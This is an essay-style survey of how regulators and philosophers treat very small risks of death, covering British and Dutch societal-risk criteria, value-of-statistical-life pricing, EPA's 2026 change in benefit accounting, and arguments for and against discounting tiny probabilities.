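In Britain, HSE considers the risk from a single major industrial site intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people have a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk that society had tolerated from the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE later estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major-hazard sites could harm 50 or more people more often than this limit.

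New houses near a plant can push the site over the criterion for population risk, even if nothing changes at the plant. Each new resident may face a risk well below the individual limit, but more people could die in a single accident. In 2007 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed giving planners its data on population risk. Its deputy chief executive, Justin McCracken, said that risks to individuals were no higher than before, according to Wired-Gov.

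The Dutch benchmark for industrial sites was stricter. For accidents that kill at least *N* people, where *N* is 10 or more, it allowed a frequency of

*F* = 0.001 ÷ *N*² a year.

For 50 deaths, this gives 0.001 ÷ 2,500, or 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British figure. The gap overstates the difference in protection, because British operators must still reduce risks below the limit where reasonably practicable, and Dutch local authorities could allow risks above the benchmark if they justified it. Since 2024 Dutch planning law has relied more on maps of the areas that a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach.

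HSE gives a single point, but analysts often extend it into a line covering other numbers of deaths by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The table compares this line with the Dutch benchmark for a plant that can have only one size of accident.

| Deaths in the accident | British line, frequency a year | Expected deaths a year | Dutch benchmark, frequency a year | Expected deaths a year |
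|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

The British line has a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the Dutch line has a slope of −2. At a slope of −1, the allowed number of expected deaths is the same for every size of accident, so 100 deaths in one accident count the same as 100 separate deaths. At a slope of −2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 100 times as bad as one that kills 10.

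Some extra weight for large accidents is reasonable, because they can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities. But 100 separate deaths bereave about as many families as one accident that kills 100 people. An authority that followed the Dutch formula strictly would accept a hundred times as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 10 people as from accidents that kill 1,000, so it could choose a plan expected to kill more people. HSE weights large accidents less rigidly. Its inspectors should take into account "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate.

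### The case for limits on individual risk

A regulator that counted only expected deaths could let a factory impose a 1 in 10 risk of death on its single neighbour, because the total would be only 0.1 expected deaths. Most people would find this unfair, especially if the factory benefited its customers but not the neighbour. A limit on individual risk protects people in thinly populated places from such high risks.

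Many philosophers also think that a person's objection to a risk depends on how large the risk is for that person. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (Burri, 2022) discusses an example by James Lenman. A careful driver enjoying the countryside imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the locals, while an equally careful hobbyist who sets off explosions in his kitchen imposes a one-in-ten risk on his neighbours. Lenman thinks the drive is permissible and the explosions are not, largely because of the difference in probability. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the law professor Gregory Keating (2018) defends legal safety standards as an expression of duties to people, which he contrasts with the aim of maximising welfare.

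Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, described the view that one person's disability for a year is worse than a day's disability for each of 365 people, as Khlaaf and West (2025) explain in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. This view supports special concern for people who bear a large share of a harm, but it does not transfer easily to small risks of death. A day's disability is much milder than a year's, whereas a death is just as bad when it results from a one-in-a-million risk as when it results from a larger one.

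These arguments support an upper limit on the risk one person must bear. They give much weaker support to a cutoff below which an agency ignores the risk, since the 340 people who die from the food additive lose as much as anyone killed by a larger risk. Defenders of the cutoff would have to argue that 340 million weak objections never add up to a strong one.

A right against imposed risk does not produce a cutoff either. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, exposes another person to a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills the victim, the thrill-seeker has surely wronged them, however small the risk was. The philosopher David McCarthy concludes that imposing any risk of death infringes a right, but that large enough benefits can justify it. On his view, even a tiny risk can therefore be wrong if it has no benefits.

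### How regulators describe the hazard and the person

In *Risk Equity* (2008), Adler argues that individual risk is the wrong thing to distribute fairly. Agencies usually measure the extra risk from one source, which may have little to do with how well a person's life goes. The person most exposed to a waste dump may still have a low overall risk of cancer and a long life expectancy.

The result also depends on how widely the agency defines the source. Suppose one factory adds 0.5 in a million to a neighbour's lifetime risk, all the factories on the same estate add 5 in a million, and all local air pollution adds 500 in a million. The neighbour breathes the same air under each definition, but the risk falls below a one-in-a-million cutoff only if the agency considers the single factory alone.

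Adler accepts that counting all toxins together would give a better picture, but it would still leave out income and non-fatal illness. An overweight, inactive man in his fifties with a high income may have a fairly short life expectancy and yet a good life overall. Adler also thinks fairness depends on both people's chances beforehand and what actually happens to them. If 1,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of early death, their risks are equal, but on average one of them dies young.

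A person's calculated risk also depends on how the agency describes that person. Adler imagines a chemical that harms only people with a very rare genetic mutation. Suppose 1 in 10 million people carry it and exposure kills all of them. The risk to a person described only as a member of the public is 1 in 10 million. If the description includes the person's genes, the risk is either zero or 100 per cent. If 340 million people are exposed, about 34 die whichever description the agency uses. Under a rule that used the first description and a one-in-a-million cutoff, the polluter would have done nothing wrong, even if the chemical benefited nobody.

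Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Burri gives the example of a country where people walk their dogs for 365 million hours a year and have 365 serious accidents, which makes the average risk one in a million per hour. A pit bull's owner may know that the breed, the route and the dog's temperament all affect the risk, but have no data on that combination. Burri concludes that moral rules should not depend on a precise risk for each individual, although averages for broader groups can still be useful.

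Predictions about large groups are less vulnerable to the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that two equally well-justified models cannot disagree substantially about a large share of a population, because researchers can use the cases where the models disagree to show that at least one is wrong and improve it. Agencies with enough data therefore have a reason to trust an estimate of total deaths more than an estimate of one person's risk.

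Adler's criticisms are strongest against treating individual risk as the basis of fairness. An agency can still use an individual limit as a practical safeguard, because estimating exposure at the nearest house is easier than predicting how everyone's life will go. Adler would have regulators estimate how each policy changes income, health and length of life across the whole population. They could then give more weight to people who are worse off. In 2008 he thought this would be feasible in the foreseeable future, if not immediately. He develops the approach further in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025).

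### Diluting a risk or splitting its source

A company can get below a cutoff on individual risk without preventing any harm, for example by diluting the hazard. Suppose a factory's emissions give 1,000 neighbours a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 each, for a total of 0.01 expected cancers. A taller chimney might spread the same emissions over 100,000 people at 1 in 10 million each. Everyone's risk is now below one in a million, but under the linear no-threshold model the expected number of cancers is still 0.01. Dilution would prevent harm if the chemical had a safe dose.

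Several rules restrict this tactic. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has barred regulators from giving a plant looser emission limits for having a chimney taller than good engineering practice requires. American hazardous-waste rules forbid companies to dilute waste instead of treating it, and a 2013 European directive forbids them to deliberately dilute radioactive material to release it from regulatory control.

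A company can also split the source. If a proposed plant would add 4 in a million to a neighbour's risk, the company could seek approval for five smaller units that each add 0.8 in a million. The Clean Air Act makes this harder by counting all equipment under common control on adjoining land as one source. A site becomes a "major source" if it could emit 10 tons a year of one hazardous air pollutant or 25 tons of several combined.

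European rules on major accidents express the quantity of each substance at a site as a fraction of its threshold, then add the fractions together. A site with 60 per cent of the threshold quantity of one toxic gas and 50 per cent of the threshold quantity of another has a total of 110 per cent, so the rules apply. This prevents an operator from avoiding the rules by storing many substances in quantities just below each threshold.

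Splitting a site can also loosen a limit on large accidents. Under the Dutch formula, a gas store that could kill 100 people was allowed an accident frequency of 1 in 10 million a year. Two separate stores that could each kill 50 would each be allowed 1 in 2.5 million, which quadruples the total expected deaths allowed. The split does have the benefit of ruling out the larger accident.

The most direct remedy is to limit expected deaths as well as individual risk. EPA's approach to air pollutants considers both, as did the 1988 international guidance on trivial radiation doses. Under that guidance, a practice that met the 10-microsievert figure for individuals qualified for exemption without further analysis only if the combined dose to everyone exposed was also no more than about 1 sievert for each year the practice continued. By the HSE conversion, 1 sievert would cause 0.05 deaths. A practice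 that gave 10 microsieverts a year to 340 million people would meet the individual criterion but not the combined one, and would cause 170 deaths a year.

Current international standards keep the individual figure but omit the combined one. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, warns against estimating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations, because the risk at such doses is so uncertain. But if the linear model is too unreliable to show that the practice would cause 170 deaths, it is also too unreliable to show that each person's risk is only 1 in 2 million.

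## Pricing small risks or ignoring them

An agency can put a price on removing a small risk instead of ignoring it. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives an example in which people pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, so the VSL is $10 × 100,000, or $1 million. This is what 100,000 people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them, not what any of them would pay to avoid certain death.

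### How economists measure the price of a risk

Many American estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one has an annual risk of death 1 in 10,000 higher and pays $1,170 a year more. Ten thousand workers in the riskier job would together receive an extra $11.7 million a year for accepting one additional expected death, so the VSL is $11.7 million, close to the figures American agencies have used in recent years. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of education, industry and region. Wage-based estimates can mislead if workers misjudge the danger or have no other job to take. Other estimates come from surveys that ask people what they would pay for a safer product.

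At $11.7 million a life, removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $11.70 to each person, however many people are exposed, and removing a risk of 1 in 10 million is worth $1.17. Economic theory explains why the price should be proportional to the probability. Suppose a person with wealth *w* has a probability *p* of dying, gets satisfaction *u*(*w*) from that wealth if alive, and gets none if dead. Then

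VSL = *u*(*w*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)],

where *u*′(*w*) is the satisfaction from one more dollar. Paying $11.70 hardly changes *w*, and removing a one-in-a-million risk hardly changes *p*, so the price per unit of risk stays almost constant. It would not stay constant for a large risk. Removing a 1 in 10 risk of death would cost $1.17 million at the same price, which is more than most people have.

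Most wage studies and surveys cover annual risks of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Spread over 70 years, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk is about 700 times smaller than the bottom of that range, so the $11.70 relies more on theory than on measurement. Even within the range, the sums people offer in surveys often don't rise in proportion to the risk reduction. James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed the surveys in 1999 and found that the sums usually rose by much less. If someone offers $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 but only $800 to remove one five times as large, the implied VSL falls from $5 million to $1.6 million. Many economists blame such answers on confusion about probabilities. Taken at face value, the answers would put a higher price per unit of risk on smaller risks, whereas a cutoff prices risks below it at zero.

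### The same rule with a price and with a cutoff

Banning the food additive that gives 340 million Americans a one-in-a-million risk would bring a benefit of 340 million × $11.70, or about $4 billion. A one-in-a-million cutoff sets this benefit to zero. If replacing the additive cost $1 billion, or about $3 a person, cost-benefit analysis would favour a ban, but the cutoff would keep the agency from considering one. Each consumer would save $3 and give up something worth $11.70 to them, so the cutoff would leave people worse off even before counting deaths. If the replacement cost $6 billion, both methods would leave the additive on the market, so the cutoff changes the outcome only when a ban would be worth its cost.

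The $4 billion may be too high. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, points out that the cases from a lifetime risk are spread over about 70 years. That makes about five deaths a year, and discounting future benefits at 3 per cent a year reduces the total to about $1.7 billion. Agencies' cautious risk assumptions also raise the figure. EPA's standard assumption was that adults drink two litres of water a day, while the measured average was about one. Correcting for these assumptions could lower the benefit severalfold but would not justify setting it to zero.

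### Adler's argument against cutoffs

Adler asks whether any major moral theory would tell a perfectly rational and conscientious official to use a probability cutoff. He starts with theories that judge a policy by its expected effect on people's welfare. For any outcome *O*, such as a flood or a death from cancer, the value of policy *A* is

P(*O*) × *W*(*A* with *O*) + [1 − P(*O*)] × *W*(*A* without *O*),

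where *W* is expected welfare and the probabilities assume that the official chooses *A*. As *O* becomes less likely, the first term gets proportionally less weight, but it does not vanish at one in a million or at any other level above zero. The same is true of a theory that counts only health.

An example from Adler suggests that theories based on rights do not support a cutoff either, even though a very small risk may not seem to wrong anyone. In the example, a polluting process saves $70 million a year but causes ten deaths, valued at $60 million using a VSL of $6 million. If people have a right against such risks, a benefit barely larger than the harm cannot justify the process. If the risk falls a hundredfold, the same saving might justify it. But if the saving also falls a hundredfold, the process is as wrong as before, even though the highest individual risk has dropped from 1 in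 10,000 to 1 in a million. Whether the process is justified depends on the ratio of benefit to harm, much as it does in the British test of gross disproportion.

Adler also considers theories that derive morality from a hypothetical contract. If the parties to the contract maximise their expected welfare, they have no reason to adopt a cutoff. If they follow the philosopher John Rawls and choose the option with the least bad worst case, they must consider every possible outcome, however improbable. Adler concludes that a defence of cutoffs has to rely on the limits of real officials, who are short of time and cannot always be trusted.

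### Saving effort and restraining officials

In an exercise on the value of new toxicity tests, EPA (2023) assumed that a traditional health assessment takes eight years and costs $4 million, excluding the write-up. At $11.7 million a life, the assessment would have to prevent about a third of a death to justify its cost. If a chemical posed a one-in-a-million risk to fewer than about 340,000 people, the assessment would not be worth its cost even if it were certain to lead to the risk being eliminated for free. If 340 million people were exposed, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 of that outcome would be enough to justify the assessment.

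The cost of analysis therefore supports a rule about when to investigate, based on the likely risk, the number of people exposed and the chance of finding a worthwhile remedy. A cutoff on individual risk approximates this rule only if the exposed populations are similar in size.

Adler sees a difficulty in working out exactly when a shortcut is justified. An official who wanted to compare the shortcut with a full analysis would have to carry out the full analysis to learn what it would recommend. The rough comparison above avoids this problem when the potential benefit is a thousand times the cost of the study, but it helps little in close cases.

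Others might defend cutoffs as a restraint on officials, who could distort a cost-benefit analysis to help an industry or pursue their own idea of the public interest. A court can enforce a fixed number more easily than a general instruction to weigh costs and benefits. Adler replies that checking whether a risk is below one in a million is far harder than checking whether a car is going 55 miles an hour, because the court must review the whole risk assessment. Where experts dispute a chemical's toxicity value, as with ethylene oxide, an official's choice of value can move the risk below the cutoff. The benefit of regulating the chemical is then ignored entirely, while in a cost-benefit analysis it would shrink in proportion to the risk estimate.

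This defence works better for thresholds based on quantities that inspectors can measure directly, such as the tons of a chemical a plant uses. Even without a cutoff, courts can also restrain agencies. Smith, Ghosh and Kanatas find in *Death v. Taxes* that early decisions generally held agencies to the specific terms of their statutes, while later ones were more willing to let agencies weigh costs and benefits and sometimes required them to.

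### False precision and EPA's 2026 decision

Another objection is that pricing small risks makes them look better understood than they are. Belzer argues that agencies report risk estimates much more precisely than the science justifies. Stating the benefit of banning the additive as $3,978,000,000 would be misleading. But an agency needs the same risk estimate to apply a cutoff, and a small error near the threshold can reverse the result. If the additive were equally likely to pose no risk or a one-in-a-million risk, the expected benefit of a ban would still be $2 billion. The uncertainty is a reason to publish a range or do more research.

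In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, partly because it said the estimates gave false precision. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) traces the change to a rule of 15 January on emissions from new gas turbines. EPA (2026) did not expect the rule to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. In its economic analysis, EPA estimated the cost of compliance but described the health effects of the pollutants in words.

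According to passages that Resources for the Future quotes, EPA thought its earlier point estimates had led the public to believe it understood these benefits better than it did. The agency said the benefits had also become more uncertain as emissions fell. It will continue to estimate emissions and will resume pricing the benefits when it is confident enough in its models.

Resources for the Future replies that EPA had long published ranges, confidence intervals and results from alternative studies, and that expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. It also objects that EPA still estimates compliance costs in dollars, although the turbine analysis has only six lines on the uncertainty of those costs. The benefits at stake can be large. In 2024 EPA estimated that a stricter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net benefits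 in 2032.

An EPA spokeswoman said that not monetising a health effect does not mean failing to consider or value it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told the same reporter that EPA was using a value of zero for lives saved. The Environmental Defense Fund also said that the agency would now ignore the value of those lives.

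The spokeswoman's distinction is sound in principle. An agency can leave a benefit unpriced without judging it small, and can still decide that it justifies the cost. If the agency judges the benefit negligible, it has decided that the benefit should not affect the choice. But an unpriced benefit can also end up counting for nothing if officials compare only dollar figures.

EPA could avoid this by calculating how many deaths a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. If each death prevented is valued at $11.7 million, a rule costing $20 million a year would need to prevent about 1.7 deaths a year, and officials could judge whether that was plausible. If EPA reports only tons of emissions, outsiders must estimate the deaths themselves.

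EPA is also considering whether to estimate benefits relative to the national air quality standards, which it describes as the divide between clean air and unacceptable pollution. This could create a real cutoff. The annual standard for fine particles is 9 micrograms per cubic metre. If EPA counted benefits only down to that level, it would assign no value to cutting pollution from 9 to 8, however many people breathed the air. When EPA set that standard in 2024, it cited evidence that the risk of death continues to fall in proportion to pollution below 9, although it was less certain about levels below 8.

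### Asking the public which risks are too small

Agencies have usually chosen their cutoffs without asking the people exposed. The risk analysts Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson put the question of cutoffs to about 1,350 members of the public. Half of their study dealt with risks and half with the costs of regulation. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, credits them with the first formal, quantitative study of the subject and says their results support one-in-a-million levels.

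| | Too small to think about | Intolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime risk of early death | 1 in 770,000 | 1 in 570 |
| Cost to one person | $25 a year | $775 a year |

Finkel and Johnson object that cost-benefit analysis lets tiny costs to many people outweigh a grave risk to a few. In their example, a policy would remove a 1 in 100 risk of death from 1,000 people if 100 million others each paid $1. Preventing ten deaths is worth $117 million at the VSL used here, so the policy would pass at $1 a person but fail at $2, even though hardly anyone would notice paying $2 and the risk is well above the level people called intolerable. Finkel and Johnson would give intolerable effects paramount, though not infinite, weight.

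This is a good argument for a limit on individual risk, but the figures don't show what to do about the additive. Its one-in-a-million risk and a $3 cost to replace it are both too small to think about, so an agency would still need some way to compare them.

Shrader-Frechette doubts that all the respondents understood the question. Of those asked about risk, 30 per cent answered none of four elementary probability questions correctly, and another 43 per cent answered only one or two. The survey also told them that scientists could confirm the probability exactly, which is rarely possible for a chemical. And it asked about one product at a time, but people carry traces of hundreds of chemicals in their bodies and might not ignore the total risk even if they would ignore a single small one.

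### Where proportional pricing fails

Proportional pricing puts a $4 billion value on preventing the additive from killing about 340 people at different times and places. It puts the same value on preventing a one-in-a-million chance of an event that would kill all 340 million Americans at once. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and VSL studies mostly measure what people will pay to reduce their own risk. They do not measure the value of a society's survival or of the future generations it would produce, so $4 billion covers only part of the value of preventing the second harm.

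An economist also cannot price the catastrophe itself by multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths. For 340 million people this gives about $4,000 trillion, more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year. A country could not pay $11.7 million per person to avoid certain death, even though each person can pay a millionth of that, $11.70, to avoid a tiny risk.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst possible outcomes of climate change could dominate its expected cost. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, for example, adds $100 billion to the expected loss. Suppose losses of $10 trillion, $100 trillion and so on are also possible. If each is 100 times less likely than the one before, the first two add $10 billion and $1 billion, and an analyst can ignore the rest. If each is only ten times less likely, each adds another $100 billion, and the total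 depends on where the analyst stops. If each is only five times less likely, each adds twice as much as the one before, so a cutoff removes the losses that add the most.

Weitzman thought that limited evidence about extreme warming could make its probability fall more slowly than its harm grows. His model also assumed that the value of each remaining unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these assumptions make society willing to give up almost anything for protection, unless the analyst sets a bound on how bad the worst case can be. The answer then depends heavily on that bound, which nobody has measured. The economist William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the result holds only under these special assumptions, and that people do not pay unlimited sums to avoid tiny chances of disaster.

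If losses are bounded, the expected loss is finite, but unlikely outcomes can still make up much of it. In a post on Crooked Timber (2018), the economist John Quiggin attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the UN's climate panel calls "extremely unlikely". The panel uses that phrase for probabilities of up to 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times one in a million. His estimate therefore gives no reason to think one-in-a-million outcomes matter much for climate policy, but an analyst who ignored everything labelled "extremely unlikely" could miss half of the expected harm.

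## Whether the practice supports ignoring tiny probabilities in rational choice

Economists who study extreme climate losses worry that a probability cutoff could hide most of the expected harm. But some philosophers think a rational person should treat a small enough probability as zero, whatever is at stake, because they fear that tiny probabilities of enormous gains or losses would otherwise outweigh everything else. If these philosophers are right, a regulator who ignores a one-in-a-million risk may be applying a general principle of rational choice.

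The philosopher Petra Kosonen illustrates the problem with two charities in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A is certain to save one life. Charity Z has a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 lives, which is ten lives in expectation. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives saved must choose Z and let one person die, even though Z will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that for any good outcome and any probability above zero, some better outcome is worth more at that probability than the first outcome is with certainty.

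### The rule and its thresholds

Suppose an option has several possible outcomes, each with a probability *p* and a utility *u*, a measure of how good the outcome is. The option's expected utility is the sum of *p* × *u*. Someone who discounts small probabilities picks a threshold *t*, replaces every probability below *t* with zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they again add up to 1. The option's value is then

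*V* = Σ *pu* ÷ Σ *p*, summing only over outcomes with *p* ≥ *t*,

and the discounter chooses the option with the highest *V*.

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested neglecting small probabilities to deal with a puzzle he had devised, now called the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game pays $2^*n* if that happens on toss *n*. Each possible length adds 2^−*n* × 2^*n*, or $1, to the expected payment. Since the number of tosses has no limit, the expected payment is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play. Someone who ignores outcomes with probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would leave out games of 14 tosses or more and value the game at about $13.

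The French naturalist Buffon proposed that threshold in 1777. According to *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), he chose it because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, because he thought it would worry nobody.

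Buffon's reason for ignoring a tiny probability depends on the time period. A 1 in 10,000 daily risk of dying comes to about 3.6 per cent over a year, so a man who rightly ignores the risk on a given day may still have good reason to make a will.

The view that tiny probabilities can be ignored has two main modern versions. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should discount very small probabilities to zero "regardless of the utilities". His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row. With that threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth about $50. He thinks other people may reasonably choose different thresholds. Smith (2014) held only that discounting is permissible. He let the threshold vary with the situation and suggested that discounting might not apply to options with finitely many possible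 outcomes. Most regulatory decisions can be described in that way, so his version may not apply to them.

### Dividing outcomes and adding up risks

Whether a risk is small enough to ignore can depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose a drug has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing a patient. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the patient should take that risk seriously. But if the death is equally likely to occur on any of ten days, each day's chance is only 3 in 100,000, and a patient who lists the days separately ignores them all. Engineers face the same problem when they divide a hazard too finely before screening it.

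One reply is to count two outcomes as the same if the person has no preference between them. This fails if the patient would slightly prefer to die later, because the ten outcomes then differ in value. A better reply is tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the ranking. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the patient would ignore that much of the probability of death and still count the remaining 2 in 10,000.

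Small risks also add up across people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a celebration. Suppose 20,000 people enjoy the noise, and the falling bullet has a 1 in 25,000 chance of hitting each of them. Under Buffon's threshold, each person ignores the danger and expects to benefit, but the bullet has an 80 per cent chance of hitting someone. Kosonen concludes that discounters must consider the crowd as a whole and give up the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for everyone.

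In another of her examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and 50,000 defence stations each have an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it, at a small cost. If all of them fire, the chance of success is about 92 per cent, but if each operator ignores their own chance, nobody fires. The operators could instead consider their combined chance of success. But then what one operator should do would depend on whether distant strangers have stations too, even though nothing the strangers do affects that operator's chance of hitting the asteroid.

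In 2016 Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection about choices made over time. Nicholas Smith and Monton both replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. For example, someone who earns $1 each time they run a 1 in 20,000 risk of death should consider that running it 20,000 times carries a 63 per cent chance of dying. The reply is sensible, but it requires a way to decide which choices belong together.

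Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that this difficulty creates a dilemma for any cutoff. If each town assesses a new chemical separately, every town may ignore its own small risk even though the chemical is almost certain to kill someone somewhere. If a regulator assesses it for the whole population over time, the regulator must also predict which other chemicals people will introduce later, which no real official could do.

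Aven and Seif answered that the principle is still useful for handling risk in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) dispute this defence. Engineers can partly avoid the dilemma by limiting the total probability of the scenarios they discard. But to choose that limit sensibly, they need to know how bad those scenarios would be, which someone who ignores tiny probabilities is not supposed to need to know.

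### Worse options and sure losses

Lundgren and Stefánsson also imagine a committee choosing paint for a playground. Two paints are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the probability of this harm is below the threshold, someone who ignores such probabilities must call the paints equally good, although one is worse in some circumstances and never better.

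A discounter could use the ignored outcomes to break ties. This gives the right answer about the paint, but Kosonen shows that it fails elsewhere. The following example uses a threshold of 3 per cent.

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and pays $90 more in the second column. But the chance of winning $100 is 1 per cent under A and 2 per cent under B, so the discounter ignores that prize in both. The discounter then divides the remaining probabilities by their total, which makes A worth 0.50 × $10 ÷ 0.99, or $5.05, and B worth 0.49 × $10 ÷ 0.98, or $5.00. The discounter therefore chooses A, the worse option, and a tie-breaking rule would not prevent this because the two values differ.

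Ignoring unlikely circumstances instead of unlikely outcomes avoids this mistake but can make preferences circular. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 2 per cent. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise, B always pays $10, and C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

A discounter who compares two options at a time prefers A to B, because A's 2 per cent chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. They prefer B to C, because C's 1 per cent chance of $1,000 is too small to count. But they also prefer C to A. C and A pay the same on 1 and different amounts on 2, so the discounter treats these numbers as separate circumstances and ignores both, since each has only a 1 per cent chance. On every other number, C pays $1 more. Someone with these preferences could pay a little for each trade and end up with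 the option they started with.

Tail discounting avoids both problems but can still lead to a sure loss. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and a ticket has a 98 per cent chance of paying $1. In the other 2 per cent of cases, the holder must toss a coin, winning $1 on heads and losing $1 million on tails. The overall chance of the large loss is 1 per cent, so the holder ignores it and values the ticket at $1. But if the toss comes due, the chance of losing $1 million is 50 per cent, and the holder will accept a free offer to cancel it.

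The holder can foresee accepting that offer, which would turn the ticket into a 98 per cent chance of $1 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. A tail discounter values that at about 99 cents, so the holder will pay half a cent in advance to have the offer withdrawn. They have then paid half a cent to keep the original ticket, with its 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million, when they could have kept it for free by declining both offers.

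A discounter could plan to refuse the cancellation and stick to the plan. They would then have to toss a coin for $1 million when they could walk away. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) considers this unreasonable even for someone who values keeping to plans, and concludes that this kind of exploitation undermines discounting.

Fanatics can be exploited too. Someone who values the St Petersburg game above any finite sum would pay $100 to exchange their winnings, whatever they were, for another game. Foreseeing this, they would pay $50 in advance to rule out the exchange. But this trap works only with a game that has no largest prize, and philosophers disagree about how much we can conclude from such infinite cases. The trap for discounters is more serious because it uses only ordinary sums of money.

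### Where to put the threshold

Buffon's and Monton's thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion. According to Lundgren and Stefánsson, Martin Peterson asked in 2002 why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001 per cent larger. Peterson answered that the boundary is vague, but people can still recognise clearly negligible risks without an exact cutoff. He thought nobody doubted that a risk of 1 in a trillion was negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether it is negligible depends on how many people are exposed. In a world of 10^20 people, a risk of 1 in a trillion to each would mean 100 million deaths.

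A vague threshold answers the complaint about precision, but it does less about the choices that someone who ignores tiny probabilities makes just above the threshold. An example that Kosonen credits to the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas shows the problem. The devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then repeatedly offers to multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below 1 in 10^21.

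A discounter who uses Buffon's threshold and values each extra year equally accepts the first 9,205 offers and refuses the next. By then the chance of immediate death is about 99.99 per cent, so discounting stops the series too late to be of much help. A higher threshold would stop it sooner, but would mean ignoring risks that most people think they should take seriously.

Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) tries to avoid these problems by sorting risks by how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur, instead of using a probability threshold. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is improbable but not abnormal, since some ticket has to win. A bridge collapsing in calm weather would be abnormal and would call for an explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to this theory as well. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De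 Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers them and suggests possible changes to the theory.

### Whether cutoffs fall as the harm grows

Buffon inferred what is reasonable from what reasonable people do, and the same argument can be made from what institutions do. Regulators, engineers and judges routinely ignore small probabilities. They have long experience and must answer for their mistakes, so perhaps a theory of rationality that forbids the practice is too demanding.

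The argument works only if institutions ignore these probabilities because they are small. Adler found no cutoff in the theory of maximising expected welfare, but an official who maximises it will still ignore some risks when investigating them costs more than it is worth. If the official ignores any expected harm below an amount *c*, a harm of size *L* goes unexamined when its probability is below *c* ÷ *L*. The cutoff for a harm ten times as large is therefore ten times lower, whereas someone who ignores probabilities because they are small uses the same cutoff for both harms.

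| Practice | Threshold for a smaller harm | Threshold for a larger harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system failures | 1 in 10 million per flight hour (a few serious or fatal injuries) | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour (loss of the aircraft) | 100 times lower |
| American federal dams | 1 in 10,000 a year (10 deaths) | 1 in 100,000 a year (100 deaths) | 10 times lower |
| American cancer decisions before 1987 | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime (few deaths expected) | 1 in a million per lifetime (whole population exposed) | 100 times lower |
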